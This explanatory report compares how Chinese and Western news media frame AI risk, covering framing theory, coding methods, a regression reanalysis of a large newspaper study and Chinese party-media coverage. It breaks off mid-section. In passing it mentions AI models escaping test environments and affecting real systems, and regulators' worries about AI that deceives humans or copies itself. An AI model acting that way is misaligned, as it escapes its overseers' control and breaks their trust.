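# How Chinese and Western News Media Frame AI Safety, and What That Means for International Coordination

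## What is a media frame, and who runs the news in China, the United States and Europe?

News media in China, the United States and Europe all report on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but they differ in tone, which risks they name, whom they blame and how they portray the other side's AI industry. These differences may matter for international coordination, which here means any arrangement between governments to limit a shared risk, from an alert channel between officials to a binding treaty. Some AI risks cross borders, and governments have discussed coordinating on them. But they can hardly agree on a remedy if they disagree about the danger, and most people who know about another country's views on AI learned of them from the news.

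News outlets vary within both China and the West. The *Wall Street Journal* and the BBC have different owners, audiences and habits, and so do *People's Daily* and a Chinese investigative magazine. Researchers who compare news coverage mostly rely on the idea of a frame.

### Frames

A media frame is a choice of emphasis that typically defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, passes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy. This definition comes from the American communication scholar Robert Entman, who described framing in *Framing* (1993) as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral judgment and American support for the other side as the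 remedy.

An invented case shows the same thing for AI. Suppose a company postpones a new model by three months because the model got out of a closed test environment. Two editors could write these headlines:

| Function | "AI model breaks out of test as company rushes to launch; scientists demand binding rules" | "Safety delay hands Chinese rivals three months in AI race" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The makers cannot contain their system | The country is losing its lead |
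| Cause | The company's haste | The company's caution |
| Moral judgment | The company was reckless | The delay is a gift to a rival |
| Remedy | Binding rules | Unstated, though most readers will supply it: launch sooner |

Both headlines could be accurate. The one on the right uses the race frame, which presents AI development as a contest between countries that one of them must win. It leaves readers to infer the remedy. This is common, and Entman did not require every text to perform all four functions. Each headline also omits the other's subject, and Entman considered omissions about as important as inclusions.

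Scholars do not all use the word this way, and de Vreese and Lecheler acknowledge in *Framing Theory* that no single definition is generally accepted. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) separates equivalence frames, which put identical information in different words, from emphasis frames, which stress different aspects of a story. In a well-known experiment on equivalence frames, retold by Entman, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as certain to save 200, but by only 22 percent when the description said that 400 would die. News frames are nearly always emphasis frames. The two headlines above give readers different facts, so a reader who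 reacts differently to them has not necessarily made a mistake.

Framing also differs from agenda-setting, which concerns how much attention a subject gets. AI's place on the news agenda changed after the early 2010s, when coverage of what had been a minor subject rose steeply (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025, *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*). Two newspapers could give AI risk equal attention, with a hundred articles a month each, but frame it differently, with one blaming reckless companies and the other a foreign government. Researchers sometimes confuse the two concepts. Graves-Sandriman found that several published "framing" studies of big data and AI end in a list of topics, which is closer to a measurement of attention.

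### How researchers count frames

Content analysis is the systematic coding of many texts, by people or software, so that researchers can count and compare their features. The study by Zai and colleagues is a fairly typical case. They began with a sample: print articles containing "artificial intelligence" or its German equivalents, from one quality paper and one tabloid each in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, between November 2020 and November 2022. That gave 2,594 articles. (They did not search for the abbreviation "AI", which pulled in too much noise, such as authors' initials.) They wrote a codebook, which is the list of categories with rules for applying them; theirs had six frames, three of which came in a favourable and an unfavourable version. Eleven trained coders read the articles and dropped those that mentioned AI without any storyline about it, leaving 1,588.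 The team then tested agreement between coders on 110 articles. Coders sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report a kappa score:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means coders agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. In the version that Zai and colleagues used, chance agreement is one divided by the number of categories. With ten categories, coders who agree 73 percent of the time would score 0.70, the team's score for frames. That is respectable, but the coders still disagreed a good deal about what an article's frame was.

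The codebook also limits what the results can show, because it has no separate frame for the AI race or for runaway AI. Zai and colleagues coded the worry that a country is falling behind its competitors as "economic consequences", and the fear of human extinction as "boon and bane", a frame that also includes the most euphoric articles.

Tone, which some studies call sentiment or valence, is whether a text presents its subject positively, neutrally or negatively. It may be no easier to measure than a frame. When Zai and colleagues ran software over the same newspaper coverage, both the software and the human coders identified progress as the most common frame, but the humans rated the coverage mostly favourable to AI and the software rated it mostly unfavourable. Zai and colleagues attributed the difference to the software's poor handling of context. Researchers now also use language models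 to measure tone, but these have problems too. Entman made a more basic objection, that coders who add up positive and negative statements treat them all as equally prominent, although readers do not.

### News in China

The Communist Party or the state controls news organisations throughout mainland China, but the outlets do different jobs. Party media, including *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and Xinhua, the state news agency, carry the official line. They can follow their source closely. In September 2026, Xinhua covered the newly published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), whose title announces the release, consists of three paragraphs from the CAC's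 own account on the social media app WeChat. The next day Qianlong (2026), a Beijing news site, ran the same paragraphs under the same title and credited them to the *Beijing News*. The text refers to "new challenges" without naming an accident or a company, assigns no blame, and presents the framework as the remedy. A researcher who samples both sites will count one government announcement as two articles.

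Outward-facing media are the state outlets that write for foreigners, such as *China Daily* and the English edition of the *Global Times*. *Kina predstavila Okvir za upravljanje bezbednošću veštačke inteligencije 3.0* (CRI, 2026) carried the same news in Serbian, on the state broadcaster's site, which links to editions in Albanian, Esperanto, Hausa and more than a dozen other languages. Two days later, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) ran with an editor's note that credits the framework to "the Chinese government" rather than to a standards committee. These outlets are the easiest Chinese sources for foreign researchers to read, but a study based on them would mostly measure how China addresses foreigners, which may differ from what Chinese readers get.

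Commercial and investigative outlets in China have more freedom to criticise companies than outsiders tend to assume. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*, an essay by media researchers, looks at 23 influential investigations published on WeChat between 2019 and 2023, most of them sceptical of AI or hostile to it. One, in the magazine *People*, described food delivery riders who risked their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. After it spread widely, two large companies promised to change their apps. The essay also finds that, unlike American and European media, Chinese media seldom follow regulation or major lawsuits closely before officials have reached a decision.

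Censorship and propaganda guidance explain part of that caution. Party propaganda departments and the CAC tell editors which stories to promote, which to drop and which wording to use, and commercial websites may republish news only from approved sources. Because most of these instructions are secret, it is hard to tell whether Chinese editors who ignore an AI accident are following an order, guessing what the order would have been, or just not interested.

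Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* fits none of these groups. It is an English-language daily with its own reporters in mainland China. It works outside the mainland's system of routine press instructions, but is subject to the national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020. Mainland censors block its website. The Chinese technology group Alibaba, which develops some of China's leading AI models, bought the paper in 2016, so the paper reports on its owner's business and its owner's rivals. Counting it as simply "Chinese" or "Western" will distort a comparison.

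### News in the United States and Europe

No propaganda department steers the press in the United States or most of Europe, so it makes sense to sort outlets by their funding and aims. Commercial outlets earn their money from subscriptions and advertising, and range from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to tabloids such as *The Sun* and *BILD*. Partisan outlets, such as Breitbart on the American right and *Mother Jones* on the left, write for readers who share their politics. Public-service broadcasters, such as the BBC in Britain and ARD and ZDF in Germany, get most of their money from licence fees or household levies and must be impartial. Their American counterparts, NPR and PBS, are much smaller, and Congress withdrew their federal funding in 2025.

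News media without censors still leave out some views. In the articles that Zai and colleagues coded by hand, journalists voiced 62.6 percent of the frames, business figures 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent; ordinary citizens barely figured. Entman found that the debate in American news before the 1991 Gulf War was over whether to attack Iraq immediately or to try sanctions first and probably attack later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly mentioned, because no important faction in Washington was arguing for it. Journalists who are free to disagree with the government can still share its definition of the problem. Publishers also have a stake in AI. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, and other newspapers have sold the company access to their articles.

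### Anquan: safety, security or both

The Chinese title of TC260's framework uses the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. Chinese readers have to infer the meaning from context, which often leaves it unclear. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) notes that the word blurs the distinction between extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models and the censorship of political topics. Some analysts write "safety/security" when they cannot tell which is meant.

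Translators have used both "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. In 2024 TC260 issued a standard for chatbots and other generative AI, and its Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) because it judged that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems. For CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), the translator had preferred "security". TC260 itself translates *anquan* both ways in the official English of *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, where it promises to prevent "AI safety risks" and to put "equal emphasis on development and security".

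Translating the Chinese word *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" loses part of its meaning. "Safety" makes a reader in London or San Francisco think of systems that fail or escape control, but *anquan* also covers the protection of Party rule. "Security" suggests hackers and censors, and leaves out engineers' worries about the systems themselves. TC260's 2024 standard covers both meanings. In the appendix, TC260 lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and including ethnic discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. In the main text, it also asks companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself.

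Analysts disagree about how much of the foreign meaning of "AI safety" the Chinese term *anquan* carries. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Alex Colville warns against wishful reading. He argues that Chinese standards put the regime's political security first, and reports that a chatbot from the company Zhipu, when given a test question about Taiwan's democratization, denied that any such process existed. But Sheehan sees a real shift towards concern about extreme risks. When the Party leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, it placed the phrase near food safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section.

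The two readings conflict less than they seem, because they rest largely on different documents. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) accept that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. They find the more detailed treatment of catastrophic risks in the second version of TC260's framework, which is guidance without legal force. Comparing counts of Chinese and English newspaper articles means very little, because a search for "AI *anquan*" brings up censorship, hacking and runaway AI together, while a search for "AI safety" mostly does not.

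### Kinds of AI risk

It is safer to sort coverage by the danger it describes than by the word it uses. Five kinds recur:

- Misuse, where people use AI to do harm, for example in fraud, cyberattacks or work on weapons.
- Accidents, where a system fails at its job without anyone intending it: invented facts, faulty code, a wrong decision in a hospital.
- Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it in time.
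- Social harm, which builds up through ordinary use, such as lost jobs, weaker skills or dependence on chatbots.
- Threats to political order, where AI undermines the way a country governs itself, or a government's hold on power.

Expert classifications of AI risk inside and outside China overlap heavily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (both unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks such as job losses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) covers five areas, from misuse and crime to catastrophic and existential risks. The organisation is based in Beijing, and contributors to its report include the online arms of *People's Daily* and the state broadcaster CCTV. So at least some people in Chinese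 party media know the full list of risks, and if their outlets leave some out, ignorance is probably not the reason.

The boundaries are not sharp, and events have moved some of them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. By November, the World Internet Conference could cite disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had gone beyond test environments and affected real systems. Anthropic's cases were arguably accidents, because the test environments were misconfigured.

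Of all the categories, political order covers the most dissimilar fears. The World Internet Conference focuses on harm to voters, using the example of a deepfake video that falsely announced Catherine Connolly's withdrawal from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. TC260's 2024 standard puts protecting the state first and treats what a chatbot might say against it as the danger. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article in an Australian think tank's publication (The Strategist, 2025), treats the state itself as the danger and uses the Chinese Communist Party as its main example.

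## What do large comparisons of AI coverage find, and how far can they be trusted?

A large comparison published in October 2026 found that North American newspapers write about AI more negatively than English-language outlets in China, India and the Middle East. An earlier comparison pointed in the same direction, and the finding is probably true for the outlets studied. It is much weaker evidence about what people in China read, because the Chinese outlets in the newer comparison are two English-language papers, the *South China Morning Post* and *China Daily*.

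The cause of the difference is also less clear than the difference itself. North American journalists may be unusually worried about AI, or gloomier about everything. If the cause is mostly general gloom, a cautionary article in the *New York Times* is weaker evidence of American fears about AI than a foreign reader might think.

### Morals and tone in twelve outlets

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched twelve outlets' coverage from January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to early September 2024 for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned 48,201 articles. Many barely touched on AI, and others matched by accident, such as stories about Air India. They therefore had the language model GPT-4o name each article's three central topics, and kept the 8,924 articles in which AI was one of the three.

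| Region | Outlets | Articles about AI |
|---|---|---|
| North America | *Wall Street Journal*, *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Globe and Mail* | 2,832 |
| China | *South China Morning Post*, *China Daily* | 1,686 |
| India | *Times of India*, *Hindustan Times*, *The Hindu* | 3,167 |
| Middle East | *The National*, *Gulf News*, Al Jazeera English | 1,239 |

They also drew 1,000 articles per region at random from the rejects, to see how the same outlets write about other subjects.

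Two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then analyzed all 12,924 articles. For each article, each model generated a one-sentence moral, one to three keywords summarizing it, and a rating of the tone as positive, neutral or negative. An article about a chatbot that leaks customers' data might get the moral "convenience should not come at the cost of privacy" and the keywords "privacy" and "responsibility". Rewording a prompt can change a language model's answer, so Piper and Pearman wrote eight versions of each prompt and assigned them at random.

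A moral is close to what Entman called a frame's moral judgment, though Piper and Pearman mean something broader, the reason for telling the story. Morals in North American coverage featured skepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias more than those elsewhere, and development, prosperity, collaboration and cooperation less.

The models rated 33.1 percent of North American AI articles negative in tone, compared with 12.8 percent in China, the lowest share, and up to 14.7 percent in the other two regions. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have what Piper and Pearman call a cautionary moral, meaning one with at least one keyword from a list of thirteen that includes "risk", "safety", "privacy" and "accountability".

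Piper and Pearman knew of only one earlier large comparison across cultures, *Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), in which Ittefaq and colleagues compared frames and tone in 12 countries. By Piper and Pearman's account, it also found North American news relatively negative. It used different, older kinds of software, so the agreement makes the result on tone more believable.

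### How much of the gap is tone?

Piper and Pearman asked whether North American articles would still draw more cautionary morals if their tone were the same as everyone else's. They used logistic regression, which adds up a score x for each article from its characteristics and turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Among articles that Gemini read with the first version of the prompt, a North American article scores 0.632 before any adjustment for tone, which corresponds to a 65.3 percent chance of a cautionary moral. An article from the Chinese papers scores 0.780 lower, at −0.148, which corresponds to a 46.3 percent chance, or 19 percentage points less.

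Adding tone to the regression changes the numbers. A negative North American article now starts at 1.207. A neutral tone takes off 0.605, a positive tone takes off 1.648, and coming from one of the Chinese papers takes off 0.430. The chances of a cautionary moral work out as follows:

| Tone of the article | North America | China |
|---|---|---|
| All tones, before adjustment | 65.3% | 46.3% |
| Negative | 77.0% | 68.5% |
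| Neutral | 64.6% | 54.3% |
| Positive | 39.2% | 29.5% |

Among articles of the same tone, the gap between Chinese and North American papers in the share with a cautionary moral is roughly half as large. The rest of the gap arose because the Chinese papers ran far fewer negative articles. With the North American mix of tones, about 55 percent of their AI articles would have had a cautionary moral, instead of 46 percent.

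For all the other regions together, the adjustment cut the gap from 15.1 points to 5.0. Piper and Pearman conclude that the general negativity of North American news largely explains the cautionary pattern. This explanation fits the Middle East very well, since the gap there nearly disappears after the adjustment, but it fits China less well, since the Chinese papers keep the largest gap of the three regions. India, which supplied about half of the articles from outside North America, pulls the average down.

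The 5.0-point figure does not depend on any single outlet. When Piper and Pearman left out each newspaper in turn, it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3. But that test was on the combined gap, so it doesn't show how the Chinese result, which comes from only two newspapers, would change if one were left out.

### What the adjustment can show about causes

A newspaper report that a chatbot gave a patient dangerous medical advice would have a negative tone and a cautionary moral, both because of what the AI did. Comparing it only with other negative articles would remove most of its contribution to the gap, even though concern about AI produced both the tone and the moral. So one would expect the fall from 15.1 to 5.0 whether North American journalists were gloomy about everything or worried about AI in particular. Piper and Pearman say that this kind of analysis cannot establish causation.

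Another problem is that the same model, Gemini, rated both the tone and the moral of each article. If it misclassifies an ironic article as hostile, it will probably also assign the article a gloomy moral. Such shared errors make tone look like a better explanation of the moral than it is.

The comparison articles are better evidence that North American coverage is negative in general. The models rated 40.8 percent of North American comparison articles negative, a larger share than for the region's AI articles. In the other regions, the share of comparison articles rated negative ranged from 14.9 to 24.5 percent. North American papers therefore seem to be more negative whatever the subject, which supports Piper and Pearman's reading.

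China again stands out. Its two papers were negative in 12.8 percent of their AI coverage, about half the 24.5 percent for other subjects. North American papers were also less negative about AI than about other subjects, but only by about a fifth. The gap between the Chinese and North American papers was about 16 percentage points for other subjects and 20 for AI. Most of the gap therefore has nothing to do with AI, but the two papers from China do seem to treat AI especially favourably.

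It is unclear what the models were rating in the comparison articles. Piper and Pearman write that they collected tone ratings for all articles, but both of the tone prompts they print ask about AI. One reads: "Is AI positively, negatively, or neutrally represented in this story?" For a story about Air India, the sensible answer would be "neutral" or that the question doesn't apply. Yet the published coefficients imply that the models rated only about 31 percent of the North American comparison articles neutral, compared with 42 percent of the North American AI articles. Most likely the models rated the general mood of the story instead, or Piper and Pearman used a different prompt from the ones they printed. Either way, the comparison is roughly valid, but the ratings may measure the treatment of AI in the AI articles and overall mood in the comparison articles.

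The comparison articles all came from a search for "AI", so they aren't a random sample of the news either, and many probably mention the technology only in passing. A better test would have used articles on other topics, such as housing or football, and asked a question about tone that suited any subject.

The tone of North American coverage also varied by topic, which complicates the idea that it was negative about AI in general. AI came off worst in articles involving politics, and badly in those about media, entertainment and law. Articles involving health care, semiconductors, retail and finance were generally more positive. If newsrooms were negative about AI out of habit, the negativity would presumably be more even across topics. During the same years, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, and authors and publishers sued AI companies. Some of the negativity may come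 from reporting on disputes that happened in the United States.

The term "negativity bias" is loaded, because the study has no neutral baseline, such as a count of the good and bad events that the papers could have covered. Without one, the gap could mean that 33 percent negative is too high or that 13 percent is too low. The Chinese state runs *China Daily*, and Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera, so some of the more positive outlets have reasons other than balance for their tone. India's large private newspapers are almost as positive, though, so state control can't be the whole explanation.

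### Caution about what?

A count of cautionary morals does not show which dangers newspapers warn about. Piper and Pearman's list groups "privacy" and "fairness" with "safety" and "risk", so an article about biased hiring software counts the same as one about loss of control. Two countries could therefore have equal scores even if their newspapers warn about entirely different dangers.

The list may also cause some positive articles to be counted as worried, because it includes "security", "trust", "responsibility" and "transparency". A *China Daily* article praising a new standard for making Chinese AI secure and trustworthy could easily get one of these keywords. State outlets publish plenty of articles like this. If the models coded them as cautionary, the real difference in worry between the Chinese and North American papers is larger than the study found.

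Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted coverage by type of risk, which is closer to what a study of AI safety needs. They found that news media in different countries prioritize different risks, and that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets differ too. They covered the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, but not China. The study that includes Chinese outlets doesn't separate coverage by type of risk.

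This matters for coordination because governments are more likely to need each other's help with some AI risks than with others. A government can deal with biased hiring software on its own, but it can do much less alone about a dangerous model released by a foreign company. If American papers are more cautious only because they write more about copyright and school essays, the difference in tone has little bearing on an agreement about losing control of AI.

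### Who is missing from the samples

Neither *China Daily* nor Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* is a normal source of news for people on the mainland. The two papers also differ a good deal, and the study doesn't mix them in constant proportions. The *Post* supplied 58 percent of the Chinese articles about AI but only 42 percent of the Chinese comparison articles. Some of the difference between how "China" covers AI and how it covers other subjects may therefore come from differences between the two papers. Piper and Pearman have released their data, so this would be easy to check.

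It is hard to tell whether this sample makes Chinese coverage look more or less positive than it is. Party media for domestic readers might be even more positive than *China Daily*, since promoting national technology is part of their job. But the WeChat investigations that Sixth Tone described were mostly hostile to AI, and no English-language sample will include them.

The "Western" sample is also limited. The study includes no European outlets, tabloids, broadcasters or strongly partisan sites, and 39 percent of the North American articles come from the *Wall Street Journal*. It compares up-market papers and should not be taken to represent Western media as a whole.

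Researchers use English-language samples mainly because they are convenient. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, collected 38,199 articles from newspaper databases covering every part of the world, then kept only the 63.9 percent that were in English. Further cleaning left 24,827 articles from 703 outlets, published between 2018 and November 2023. They found the coverage mostly neutral to positive, but more reserved on regulation and security.

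This sounds like the opposite of gloomy American news, probably in part because the sample included many company press releases, which don't usually describe a new product as dangerous. PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute these releases, supplied 3,076 of the articles, about one in eight. The *New York Times* supplied 128.

The search terms also affected which articles were included. Xian and colleagues searched for "large language model", its abbreviation, and the names of American models such as ChatGPT, PaLM and LLaMA. An article about a Chinese chatbot would turn up only if it used the general term or mentioned an American model. The headlines they quote from the *South China Morning Post* describe the products of Baidu and Alibaba as an alternative and a rival to ChatGPT. A researcher who used this sample to study how the press portrays Chinese AI would find many stories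 about Chinese companies catching up, partly because the search terms favored such stories.

Publishers can also frame an issue differently for different audiences. *Narratives at Conflict* (2024), a study of some 8,000 articles from Russia-backed disinformation campaigns, found that the framing of the same issue changed consistently with the language of the target audience. Findings about Russian disinformation may not apply to ordinary Chinese journalism, but they are a reason to check whether *China Daily* matches the Chinese-language press before assuming that it does.

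### When software does the reading

25,000 articles are too many for a team to read, so the large comparisons depend on software. Older studies mostly used topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same articles, without using the words' meanings. Researchers then decide what each group is about. In Zai and colleagues' newspaper articles, one group contained "firm", "investor", "boom", "venture" and "nvidia", and they labelled the group economic optimism.

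The weakness of this method is that a group of words can show what an article is about, but not how the article frames it. "Nvidia", "investor" and "boom" would also appear often in an article warning that the boom is about to end. The version that Zai and colleagues used also estimated tone to separate such cases, but its ratings were still the opposite of the human coders'. Software that counted speakers by searching for names was no more accurate. It attributed 32.8 percent of the voices to politicians, about ten times the share that human coders found, because it counted politicians who did something in an article, whether or not they voiced an opinion about AI.

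Language models are better at context than topic models, so Piper and Pearman's results are probably more reliable than a topic model's would have been. They had people check the keywords for 100 articles, and the checkers found 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. That is encouraging, but moderate relevance is a low standard, and the two models often produced different keywords. Their rankings of the ten most common keywords had an overlap score of 0.32, where 1 would mean identical lists. Piper and Pearman report no human check of the tone ratings, which most of their argument depends on.

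The two models also differed in how often they labeled articles as cautionary. With the same prompt and the same North American articles, Gemini had a 65 percent chance of labeling an article's moral as cautionary, and GPT-4o had a 48 percent chance. Switching models changed the result almost as much as switching from North American to Chinese papers, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the share of North American articles that are cautionary. The comparison between regions can still be sound if the models made similar mistakes in every region, because both were used on articles from all of them.

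Unequal mistakes can create a gap from nothing. The share of articles that software labels as negative is:

measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

The hit rate is the proportion of negative articles that the software catches, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of other articles that it wrongly calls negative. Suppose 20 percent of articles in both English and Chinese are negative. The software's hit rate is 90 percent in English but 70 percent in Chinese, where criticism may be less direct, and its false alarm rate is 5 percent in both languages. It will label 22 percent of English articles and 18 percent of Chinese articles as negative, and a study may well mistake this for a real difference in coverage.

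With a few hundred hand-coded articles in each language, researchers can estimate the hit rate and the false alarm rate, then use them to correct the measured share. They subtract the false alarm rate from the measured share and divide the result by the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. For the Chinese articles, this gives (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.20, which is the true share.

The same formula suggests that the gap in tone that Piper and Pearman found is real. The models labeled 33.1 percent of articles in the North American papers as negative, and 12.8 percent in the Chinese papers. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent for both groups and a hit rate of 95 percent for the North American papers, the true shares could be equal only if the models missed about 70 percent of the negative articles in the Chinese papers. That is hard to believe for ordinary news articles in English.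 The 5-point gap in cautionary morals is much less certain, since fairly modest differences in error rates could produce it or hide a larger one.

Translating Chinese articles into English before coding them would introduce more errors. Software could classify the same sentence about *anquan* under accidents or hacking, depending on whether the translator chose "safety" or "security". An article that repeats the official call for "equal emphasis on development and security" might also look cautious in English, while a Chinese reader would skim over the phrase as routine.

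### How old the evidence is

Piper and Pearman published in October 2026, but the newest article in their data is from September 2024. The data therefore predate the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that was little known abroad until January 2025, when it released an open-weight model that competed with leading American ones. Its rise gave Chinese papers a national success to celebrate and American papers a rival to worry about. The data also end well before the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

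Piper and Pearman expect the regional pattern to last because it seems to depend on journalistic habits that change slowly. They may be right about general tone, but their argument is less convincing for AI, where events have changed so much, and a study that stops in 2024 cannot settle the question.

The newer counts are of limited help. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, but headlines alone are a poor guide to whom an article blames or what remedy it suggests. Carma, a media monitoring company, looked at 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 outlets around the world. *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, published by Middle East AI News, reports that Carma found 57 percent of the coverage positive, with Europe more cautious than the Middle East and North Africa. This at least suggests that AI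 coverage did not turn negative everywhere after 2024, but it doesn't show how the media covered loss of control.

### What a study of Chinese-language news would need

None of these comparisons sets Chinese-language news beside Western news. Researchers have studied Chinese-language newspapers on their own, including regional dailies, but counts made with different categories in different countries do not line up. A proper comparison looks feasible, especially now that language models read Chinese well. It would need several things that the existing studies lack:

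- **More outlets, sorted by their job.** Party media, commercial outlets and investigative accounts on WeChat should each get their own results. To detect a difference of 5 points when about 20 percent of articles are negative, a study needs roughly 1,000 articles in each group. But the number of outlets matters at least as much, since 1,000 articles from one newspaper are evidence about one newspaper.
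- **Searches for dangers as well as for *anquan*.** Useful terms would include *shikong* (失控, "out of control") and the names of Chinese and foreign models. The team should also read a random sample of AI articles that the search missed, to find out what kinds of warning it overlooks.
- **Two ways of counting reprints.** Counting a reprinted Xinhua text once shows what journalists wrote, and counting every copy comes closer to what readers saw.
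- **Prompt archiving.** Censors can remove an article after publication, so a sample collected a year later may be missing some of the most critical pieces.
- **Coding in the original language.** Coders should use one codebook for all countries, with categories for separate risks, for who gets the blame and for the proposed remedy. Some bilingual coders should read articles from both sides, and the team should publish the software's error rates for each language.

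The design should also include the Chinese and English versions of the same outlet, such as Xinhua or the *Global Times*, which both publish in the two languages. If their Chinese and English articles on the same events were similar in tone and in the risks they mention, the existing English-language studies would deserve more trust. If the articles differed, researchers could measure the difference and would know whether *China Daily* overstates or understates the level of concern in Chinese coverage.

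## How do Chinese media write about the dangers of AI?

Chinese media write about the dangers of AI quite often, and some of their coverage is hostile to the technology, but they rarely blame the state. Party media present AI as a national opportunity whose risks the government has under control. Commercial and investigative outlets criticize companies, mostly for what their algorithms do to workers and customers. Chinese expert and official documents have mentioned the risk of losing control of AI since 2021, but the subject seems to reach ordinary news readers mainly when a leader talks about it, a regulator publishes a document or Americans warn about it.

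### Development and security in party media

Party media tend to mention AI *anquan* together with "development", much as TC260 promises equal emphasis on the two. Sheehan points to an older party saying that puts development first: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." If falling behind the United States is itself the danger, a call for more security can be an argument for building AI faster, even though the pairing sounds like a balance between speed and caution.

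The balance between the two halves also changes over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between control and growth, depending on how advanced the leaders think Chinese AI is and on the state of the economy. Party media follow policy, so what they publish when policy favors growth is a poor guide to what they will publish when it favors control.

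On 17 August 2026, *People's Daily* ran two matching columns about AI under its masthead, laid out like a traditional couplet. In the left-hand column, the paper promised Chinese readers AI that is "beneficial, safe, and equitable", and in the right-hand one it promised to share AI's benefits with developing countries. China Media Project (2026) reads the page as a guarantee from above, in which citizens have little say. A headline on a state news portal eleven days earlier, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Shen, 2026), compares AI to a fine horse that needs good handling, which implies that AI is worth keeping and that the only question is who controls it.

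Jobs are a harder subject for party media, because many readers are already worried. In June 2024, while Baidu was introducing driverless taxis in Wuhan, a local taxi firm accused tech companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The phrase spread widely on social media. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told him the outcry made officials take job losses, and the public's fear of them, seriously. One of his contacts described a strike in which taxi drivers paralyzed the driverless service by ordering cars and cancelling at the last minute. Sheehan found no trace of the strike online, so it may have been a rumor, or censors may have removed the evidence.

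Party media have since tried to calm the public. In March 2026 a *People's Daily* commentary argued that AI is not taking people's jobs and recommended lifelong learning. *Science and Technology Daily*, another official newspaper, ran the headline "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable", and told online platforms to stop scaring people about being left behind. Xinhua was tougher on employers. After an arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company could not fire someone just because AI could now do the job, Xinhua argued that companies choose to adopt AI and must bear the risks themselves. Sheehan sees these commentaries partly as a way of working out policy in public and partly as "guiding public opinion".

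Some party outlets put part of the responsibility on users. *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* ("When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?") (Wang, 2026), a page in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, warns that students who hand their thinking to AI could lose the ability to think for themselves, and compares this to eating bread that someone else has chewed. In October 2025 *China Youth Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, devoted an opinion page to living with AI. Hu (2025) wrote about the skill of reading and judging data, and the editors asked what rules AI providers should follow. These pieces do criticize the technology, but mildly, and their remedies are better habits and better rules.

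### Counts of Chinese-language coverage

*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020) examined 140,000 articles about AI that appeared on People's Daily Online and WeChat between 2015 and 2018. It is one of the oldest studies of Chinese-language coverage and probably the largest. Coverage on the two platforms was similar, though Zeng et al. had expected writers on WeChat to challenge the official view. Government agencies and technology companies dominated both, most articles were about economic potential, and there was little critical debate.

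Zeng and colleagues used a topic model to sort the articles, and found no prevalent topic on People's Daily Online that dealt with social or ethical questions. For tone, they counted words:

tone = positive words / (negative words + 1)

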